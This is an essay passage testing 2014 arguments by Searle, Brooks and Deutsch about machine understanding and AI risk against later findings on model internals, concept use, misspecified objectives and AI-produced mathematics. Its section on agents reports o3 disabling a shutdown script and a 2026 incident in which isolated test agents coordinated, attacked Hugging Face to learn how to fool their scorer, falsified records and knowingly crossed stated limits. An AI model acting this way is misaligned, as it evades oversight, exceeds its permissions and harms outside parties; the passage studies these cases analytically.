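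One pattern can also serve several purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. This bears on Brooks's complaint that a machine has no sense of when its knowledge applies. But only 76 of 192 swaps worked in trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, rising to 101 when the researchers made the swaps twice as strong. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active.

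The evidence on cats and salamanders is more ambiguous. After a model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale" and "fish", but also "submarine". At that stage, the activity seems to reflect what people mention together as much as what kind of thing a shark is. After eight animals, it showed mostly animal words, so the model had picked out the category.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active of these patterns at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the sentiment of a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. In another test, they swapped the "Spanish" pattern for the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour"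 as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. These results support Brooks's warning about fluent machines, because fluency and reasoning can depend on different processes. But the answers to the two-step questions show that an intact model can find an unstated fact and use it to reach another, so it can work out at least some of what its knowledge implies.

The method has serious limits. It finds only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how those concepts fit together. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought that spiders have eight legs or from three unrelated associations. Anthropic was also studying its own products. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, reports that Nanda, who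 now leads a team at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of the findings on a model whose internal settings are public.

### Can a model say how it knows?

People aren't very good at this either, but they can usually describe how they did a sum. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining two processes, one that estimated the total and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned how to add separately from how people explain addition.

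The 2026 experiments found a closer connection in some cases between a model's reports and its internal activity. The researchers told a model that somebody might have planted a thought in it and asked it to report anything it detected. When they inserted the pattern for "lightning" while it read the question, it reported lightning without having mentioned it earlier in its answer. It reported the planted concept in most trials. A model can therefore sometimes report on its internal activity, but its account of its own methods may be false.

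### Accurate predictions from the wrong structure

Some of the evidence against understanding comes from networks that make excellent predictions. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave legal routes, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist. The networks also performed badly on detours, where a driver with a sound mental map would have found another way round.

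A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried the same idea on the solar system. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving round their suns, and it learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly. They then gave it further training to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

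where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers used software to look for a formula that fitted the network's answers. It found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which would make gravity equally strong at any distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the researchers replaced the network with a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

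This shows that accurate prediction doesn't prove a system has found the underlying law. The result is weaker evidence that the network had no useful model at all. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very well without a law of gravitation, and the simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so the network didn't need to work out forces for the original task. Deutsch could fairly say that the network had learned to predict orbits without having an explanation of them.

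Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. The predictions were mostly poor, even though such models can recite Newton's law. The prompt labeled the forces only as "outcomes", so the models had to recognize that the law applied, which is one of the abilities Brooks found missing in 2014. Five solar systems are too few to show how common the failure is, and newer models have since replaced all three.

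The team also returned to Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network already trained on Othello on 100 labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled other sequences. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while a network with no previous Othello training scored 0.71. The first network scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, and the second scored 0.84.

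The networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained some of the networks to reproduce the whole board, the results often had some discs wrong but still allowed the correct legal moves. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as their original task required.

But the paper's own figures show that this partial knowledge was useful. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, the network with Othello training was right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for the one without it. The findings are compatible with the earlier experiments if Othello-GPT contains a good deal of information about the board and uses it to choose moves but, unlike a person who understood the game, doesn't automatically rely on it when learning something new from a few examples.

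### Correct definitions and wrong examples

The most awkward results for language models come from tests of whether they use concepts reliably. When a person can define a haiku, others assume that she can recognize one. Exams depend on this assumption, because they can't check every use of a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that the assumption may fail for language models, because they may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. They named the problem after the fake villages of Russian legend.

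The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to judge whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

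Where a model had given a correct definition, it failed 40 per cent of the time at producing examples and 40 per cent of the time at editing them. The paper gives 55 per cent for recognizing examples, but on a scale where guessing counts as 100 per cent. Guessing gets half of such questions wrong, so the actual error rate was

0.55 ÷ 2 = 0.275,

or a little over a quarter. This is still a high rate for somebody who has just defined the term.

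The researchers also checked whether models gave consistent answers. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in about 32 per cent of cases, and o3-mini's in fewer than 2 per cent. In a broader test, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and then marked its own answers. In this test, o3-mini's marks differed from the expected ones about a third of the time.

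The two tests can't both be good measures of one general quality called understanding, because they rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 did nearly worst on the first and best on the second, while Gemini 2.0 did well on the first and worst on the second.

Another weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. They print examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and some are convincing. But many economics students can define a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. Without a human error rate, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is peculiar to machines. The models were also from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't measure how often today's models fail.

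Even so, the study's data support Brooks's distinction between performance and competence. In these models, giving a correct definition was a poor guide to performance on other tasks. The practical lesson is to test a model on the uses that matter. A model that fails some of those tests may still understand something, since reliability comes in degrees.

### Why Searle would not have been moved

None of this evidence, for or against, shows whether language models consciously grasp meaning. The man in the Chinese room could follow rules for keeping a grid of marks and updating it after every symbol. The grid might track an Othello board, and altering it would alter his replies, but he still wouldn't know that he was playing a game. The models' mistakes wouldn't have helped Searle's case either, because he had always assumed that the room's answers were perfect.

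Searle could add that "spider" is only the researchers' name for a pattern of numbers. The experiments count somewhat against this. Replacing the pattern changes the number of legs the model gives, whether or not anybody has named the pattern, and replacing "France" with "China" changes the capital, language and continent to match the facts about China. It would be hard to find another interpretation of the patterns, such as one about chess moves, that fits the results as well. But Searle could accept that the patterns carry information about spiders and still deny that anything in the machine is aware of a spider.

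Some neuroscientists define consciousness in a way that would let such experiments count as evidence about it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that a person is conscious of something when it enters a "global workspace", from which many processes in the brain can use it. In their part of the commentary, they say that being conscious of something is having it in this workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They think the patterns found in Claude come close to such a workspace, but they urge caution because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own past. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

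Searle would have rejected the definition because it identifies consciousness with a way of processing information. He held that consciousness depends on the physical powers of the system doing the processing. Experiments on a language model can show whether it has a workspace of this kind, but not whether having one is enough for consciousness.

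## Can a machine be dangerous without consciousness or intent?

Searle concluded in 2014 that computers have no real motives and so can't set out to destroy anybody, and Brooks thought that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own. Most defenders of the risk argument reply that it still works if machines have no minds, and they don't try to prove that machines have them.

### Conceding the point about minds

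Bostrom had made this reply before Searle reviewed his book. MIRI points to two passages in *Superintelligence* that the review ignores. In one, Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. In the other, a footnote, he says he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He thinks it could, but says the question "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book".

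Chalmers measures intelligence by outputs, and his argument likewise depends only on "apparently superintelligent outputs". A weapon designed by a machine can work even if nothing in the machine understood the design.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thinks Searle "has this backwards" and supports the reply with examples. Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe without first needing to find out whether they were conscious. Computers that ran the whole world economy and kept everyone company would be far more dangerous than cars. Hibbard also describes how a machine built to win approval might, without malice, delude itself about what it observes or modify the people whose approval it seeks.

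Hibbard is a little unfair to Searle. He objects to a sentence in which Searle calls behaviour "irrelevant" if the inner processes are wrong, but that sentence is about how to build an artificial brain, where the inner processes do matter. Searle agrees elsewhere in the review that a computer can fly an aeroplane without being conscious, which implies that an unconscious computer can also crash one.

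In its 2015 reply to Searle and Brooks, MIRI uses Searle's favourite example, Deep Blue, to argue that a machine can be dangerous without consciousness or intent. If you were trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue was steering and that could crush you, you would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it met Searle's conditions for really playing chess. MIRI says that words like "goals" and "beliefs" are convenient shorthand for describing such a system and that Bostrom's argument doesn't need them. People also plan for bears without knowing whether bears are conscious, and an invasive species can wipe out its competitors without hating them.

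This is a good answer to Searle, because his last step infers a lack of danger from a lack of motives, and that fails if a system can do harm without motives. But the chessboard image depends on a machine being as good at rearranging the world as Deep Blue was at rearranging chess pieces, and Deep Blue had fixed rules and could see the whole board. The image also doesn't explain why a machine would crush people if nobody built it to do that.

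### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) explains that an optimizer, a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some objective, often pushes things the objective omits to extremes. For example, a heating controller whose objective omits fuel use may burn an extreme amount of fuel.

Suppose that a machine divides ten units of a factory's labour between making goods and keeping the local river clean. Let *x* be the units that go into output and *y* the units that go into the river, so that

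x + y = 10.

The owners score the machine on output alone. The highest possible score is 10, which requires *x* = 10 and *y* = 0. The machine has no hostility toward the river, but each unit of labour spent on it reduces output by one unit, so the highest-scoring plan spends none there.

Now suppose that the people of the town want both things, and that the value of the result to them is *x* times *y*.

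| Labour for output (*x*) | Labour for the river (*y*) | Machine's score | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

While the machine's score rises from 2 to 5, the town benefits, and the owners could reasonably conclude that they chose a good objective. The harm comes later, as the machine gets even better at the same task, which is why Russell worries about capable systems in particular.

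Giving the river a small weight in the score may not help. If the score is *x* + 0.1*y*, moving one unit of labour to the river loses 1 point and gains 0.1, so the machine still gives it none. If the owners could write down the town's actual values, *x* times *y*, the machine would choose five units of each. Russell argues that nobody knows how to do that for everything people care about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a general version of the problem in which a person cares about a set of features of the world, resources are limited, and the machine's objective refers to only some of those features. They worked out the exact conditions under which optimizing any such objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. They also found that the person does better if the objective can refer to every feature, or if she can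 revise it over time.

The result depends on those conditions. If the river stayed clean without labour, the machine would have no reason to neglect it. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also objects that Russell's claim is "not immediately obvious" when the machine only has to keep its variables at plausible values instead of maximizing them. A factory that needs six units of output could leave four for the river. But as the post's title implies, a demand for steadiness can be dangerous too. A machine that must deliver exactly six units every day might use the other four to guard against strikes and breakdowns.

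Designers can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the goal brings a large reward, M, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that brings little. Suppose a full cycle takes 100 steps. A system that pursues the goal averages roughly M/100 per step. If the designers also give a reward of M/20 for each step spent at the intermediate stage, staying there yields five times as much, so the system never reaches the goal.

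*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes a similar difficulty in economics, called the principal–agent problem. An employer who can't observe everything a worker does pays for what she can measure, and the worker neglects the rest. But a human worker usually knows that the employer didn't want a river poisoned, and may care about the river himself. Russell's argument applies to a machine with nothing that functions like that knowledge or concern.

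### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

MIRI offers a real case of harm without malice. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the American stock market with orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) found that while processing 212 customer orders, the program sent out more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes because it couldn't detect when an order had been filled. MIRI puts the firm's loss at $440 million before tax, and the SEC puts it at more than $460 million.

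The case shows how much damage a mindless program can do before anybody stops it, but it falls far short of step 5 of the risk argument, in which a very capable system acts against people's interests and is hard to stop. Knight Capital's program had no plan and didn't adapt to get around the people trying to control it. Step 5 also needs a machine that pursues the wrong thing competently, and this program couldn't count its own completed orders. MIRI says Bostrom's argument assumes that a mismatch between what programmers intend and what they write wouldn't necessarily incapacitate the machine. Knight Capital doesn't support that assumption, since the mistake itself caused the counting failure.

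The SEC's findings also help the critics, because they describe human failures that people could have corrected. Knight Capital's program still contained a function the firm no longer meant to use, which the firm had made defective in 2005 by moving some code. The firm had no check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them.

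### Three answers from the critics

Searle could say that this is what he meant. If a computer has only the purposes that people give it, the fault and the remedy both lie with people. Jaron Lanier (2014), a computer scientist, develops a version of this answer in *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that prompted Russell's piece. He imagines cheap drones that kill people at random, sent out by teenagers or terrorists in one scenario and by an AI in the other. He thinks it makes little difference who sends them, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. In either case, he thinks society has to stop killer drones from spreading, and he calls the worry about autonomous algorithms a distraction from that political problem.

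Russell agrees with part of this. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, he has said since the 1990s that a relatively straightforward change in how people design AI would reduce the risk. The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe are also for designers to carry out. But a danger is no smaller because designers are to blame for it. A badly designed dam has no purposes either, and it can still endanger the people living below it.

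Faults are also harder to trace in newer systems. Engineers could find the defective code in Knight Capital's program because somebody had written it. A large neural network's behaviour comes from training, and its makers may not know what it has learned to do until it does it. Lanier's advice about actuators is sound for drones, but a program that writes software acts through an internet connection, and cutting that connection would often make it useless.

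A second answer is that a sustained campaign against people may require the understanding that Searle and Brooks say machines lack. To outwit people trying to stop it, a machine would have to predict what they will believe, notice when a plan has failed and think of another. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule out a machine needing something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do, but adds that finding out a machine was conscious wouldn't obviously change how dangerous it was.

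Searle can't easily use this answer. In his Chinese room argument, he grants that a program could converse as well as a native speaker without understanding anything. If perfect conversation doesn't require understanding, he needs some special reason to think that good strategy does. Brooks can use the answer more easily, because by "understanding" he means a set of abilities, and a machine without them would be easier to beat. But a machine that acquired those abilities would have all the understanding that the danger requires, so Brooks's answer becomes a forecast about when that will happen.

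Deutsch argues that only a person can defy its makers. On this view, a machine that isn't a person can malfunction but can't rebel. Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* (2021) quotes an essay in which he asks how anyone could test for disobedience. He jokingly imagines it as a compulsory school subject, with daily lessons, a test at the end of term and presumably extra credit for not turning up. Similarly, a machine that breaks a rule because its makers trained it to is still doing what they wanted.

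Deutsch may be right about rebellion, but his argument would exclude only the danger of a machine that rejects its makers' authority. It would leave the danger Russell describes, in which an optimizer ruins the river by doing what its owners score it on.

### Agents that attacked a company to pass a test

When Searle and Brooks wrote in 2014, no machine pursued an unassigned aim for days at a time. Some evidence of unassigned aims came in 2025, when the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model, while working on maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. In a few runs it did this even though it had instructions to allow the shutdown. But it also had instructions to solve the problems, and it may simply have given those more weight.

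Much stronger evidence came from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models by giving tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through many steps. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI told the agents that any other route would count as a failure, but an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible by the permitted route.

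Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to some of its private records and code.

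Nobody had told the agents to do this. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject answers obtained that way. The investigators concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. "Expected" and "purpose" are shorthand here, as MIRI allows, for what the agents wrote in their reasoning and then did.

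The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 aimed to obtain shared infrastructure or login details more generally, and 21 expressed a wish to help the other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

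As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were wrong about the scorer. It didn't read the records, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Good strategy may require an accurate understanding of the opponent, as the critics' second answer suggests, but these agents broke into a real company without understanding the test they were trying to pass.

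The incident also weakens the claim that a machine has only the purposes people give it. OpenAI gave the agents the aim of passing, but not of deceiving the scorer or attacking another company, and the agents often recognized that these were out of bounds. One wrote that the user had authorized only the practice server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Deutsch could deny that any of this was defiance, since he doesn't think such systems are persons. If so, a system that can't defy anybody can still knowingly exceed its instructions, at least in the sense that it states the limit and then crosses it.

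Searle could accept every fact in the report and still say that the agents only behaved as if they had aims. Their written reasoning doesn't prove that they had any, because models can describe their own workings falsely, as Claude did when it explained how it added two numbers. But the investigators could also follow what the agents did over several days, and the actions fitted the stated aims. Hugging Face's safety didn't depend on whether those aims were real or only apparent.

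The behaviour partly matches instrumental convergence. The agents sought access and resources that might be useful for many purposes, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. But some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others, which is contrary to self-preservation. One agent with a very large work budget left agreed to end its run early after others pressed it, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated one another's requests as instructions.

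The agents also lacked the fixed final goals of Bostrom's examples. Many took up a new project soon after reading about it, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. They kept their aims long enough to do damage, but the aims also spread between agents and changed with the discussion. It now looks more plausible that capable machines will have goals, as the risk argument assumes, but less plausible that a machine will have one unchanging goal.

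Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), comparing the incident with those known six months earlier, which typically involved single agents that altered tests or opened answer files. By comparison, she says, this one feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that such an operation could grow as the company handed over more of its work. A commenter replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task.

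The commenter's reading fits most of the agents' motives, though not the sacrifices. It also isn't reassuring, because the danger Russell described is a system that tries very hard to get a good score and ignores whatever the score leaves out. But Cotra's figure is an impression, and the rest of the way could be much harder. The agents' more ambitious schemes for fooling the scorer mostly failed. Many of their leading coordinators stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because something outside the test ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those locked out only noted that they had lost access, or waited for it to return.

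A more capable system might have hidden better from people. About 7 per cent of the agents' records contained falsified entries. But those the investigators found were small tests, and the reasoning they saw was about deceiving the scorer, not the staff. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the large volume of material, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

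## Can machines create new knowledge, and can trends predict it?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inventive, but they were trying to pass somebody else's test. Deutsch and Bringsjord both say that machines lack a deeper creativity, and they don't mean the same thing by it. At least four kinds of work count as creative:

- solving a problem that somebody else has set
- producing a proof or design that nobody had before
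- explaining why the proof or design works
- choosing which problem matters

A person can create new knowledge without posing a new problem. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the problem was about 350 years old.

Deutsch requires the machine to choose its problem and explain its work, and the test he accepted from Altman included both. He would apparently also take a proof of the Riemann conjecture as a sign that the machine could do these things. Bringsjord's Lovelace Test requires a remarkable new work that the machine's designers can't account for. The judges may specify what they want, so the machine doesn't have to choose the problem. It also doesn't have to explain what it has made.

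### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all tiers, and in June 2026 it published a corrected version that kept 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 in September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

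The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections explain little of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same error rate as the rest and no model could score on a faulty problem, the 5 per cent score would have been about 9 per cent on the sound problems alone.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests learning in unfamiliar environments. The player gets something like a simple video game with no instructions, and has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every environment. The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July.

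GPT-6 Astra has two scores from the same day in September, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it plays. Much of the skill therefore depends on software around the model, though a company that sells the model can also sell that software.

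Working out a game's unstated aim is a small case of guessing and checking, so ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to Deutsch's idea of thinking than chess does. But the designers put the aim there for the player to find. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

### Open problems

Claims about unsolved problems need more care. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

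Seven months later, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that the field's top journal would probably have published if people alone had written it.

Epoch then set up a stricter test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). From the 652 problems still unsolved in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 he thought most difficult and interesting. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It can use an offline library of mathematics papers but not the internet. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and a separate program checks that the proof is of the right statement.

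GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved a total of five, at a cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three, so some failures may have been bad luck. But 172 attempts on other problems produced no solutions.

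Having to write in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary research. The unit-distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean version had to prove a deep known result from first principles.

By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

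### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed full or partial success on

372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9 per cent.

The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI mostly used a single prompt, in which it told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open".

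One manuscript comes close to the achievement Deutsch named. According to the Riemann conjecture, the important zeros of a certain function all have a real part of exactly ½. The manuscript contains a claimed proof by OpenAI's model that none has a real part above ⅞. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers, who wrote that for a human it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". It is not a proof of the conjecture, so Deutsch doesn't have to concede yet.

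At first only 127 of the 372 had proofs in Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error that ruined its argument and the other two relied on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more.

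In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the solved problems were the ones closest to existing methods.

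OpenAI has since made bolder claims. On October 26 it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time any algorithm needs to solve a certain kind of logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. Specialists had long believed the hypothesis, so if the disproof holds, the model did more than repeat the consensus in its training data. OpenAI released the disproof with a Lean version, and Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams will lead the review. On the same day OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has shown the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, so the proof can't yet count as evidence.

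On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Three independently written checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), though nobody has documented a full review by mathematicians.

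A day later came a claim about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. OpenAI's model had already found a method whose work grows roughly as n^(9/4) for grids with n rows, and it now claimed that no method can do better. For n = 10,000, the claimed minimum is

½ × 10,000^(9/4) = 500 million

multiplications or divisions, against a trillion multiplications by the textbook method. The Lean proof covers only part of the claim. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, mentions a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent can fall to 2. At least one of them is wrong.

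Even if many of these results fail, it is no longer reasonable to say that machines only solve problems whose answers people already know. Under Bringsjord's test, the remaining question is whether engineers can explain how the model found its proofs.

### Can anyone say why the proofs work?

A Lean check confirms that every step follows, but a person can accept every step and still not see why the result is true. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16). One proof uses algebra: n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so if the rule holds for one number, it holds for the next. Another starts with a square of dots and adds an L-shaped border, which always takes the next odd number of dots. Both proofs are valid, but the picture makes it easier to see why the pattern has to continue.

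Many of OpenAI's manuscripts do badly by this standard. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her it "would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

Anyone who reads a paper to learn why a certified result is true may be reading a different proof from the one that was certified. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean code don't match. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI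 says that its models may have found two solutions.

Some specialists have found more to learn from in AI-generated proofs. Henry Yuen proved a partial result about quantum games in 2016 but left the stronger version open. An OpenAI model produced a claimed proof of the stronger version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says that this proof starts from his paper and overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques from neighbouring fields. He called the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". Root.cz reports that several of the recent results in computer science share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with more than two dimensions). An idea that works on several problems is closer to what Deutsch calls an explanation than a technique that works on only one is.

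Bad writing doesn't prove bad understanding either. Mathematicians have written important papers that almost nobody could follow. Researchers could test the model's understanding more directly by asking it which assumptions a proof needs, or what would happen if one changed, and checking its answers. Deutsch's requirement that a good explanation be hard to vary suggests a similar test.

### Who chooses the problem, and whose idea was it?

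OpenAI supplied the 4,000 problems, and mathematicians had posed most of the famous ones long before. Some of the problems were so specialized, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find problems it can solve, though that is easier than finding important ones.

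A more revealing case is a step in the matrix paper's proof. The step is a result about element distinctness, the problem of checking whether any two items in a list are the same. It implies that the number of logic gates a circuit needs for this task grows faster than the length of the list. Computer scientists had wanted such a result since the early 1970s, but OpenAI didn't announce it. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the paper, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had seen its importance. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), he suggests that it may matter more than the result about matrices.

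The proof still needs independent confirmation. If it holds, the model produced a major discovery and people recognized it as one. But the paper addressed a different question, and a model might well have picked out the step if asked which parts were most important.

Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who advises OpenAI on its mathematics, says that the importance of a problem is "eventually measured by the new avenues it opens up". Nobody can yet judge by that measure how well a machine chooses problems, or how well OpenAI did.

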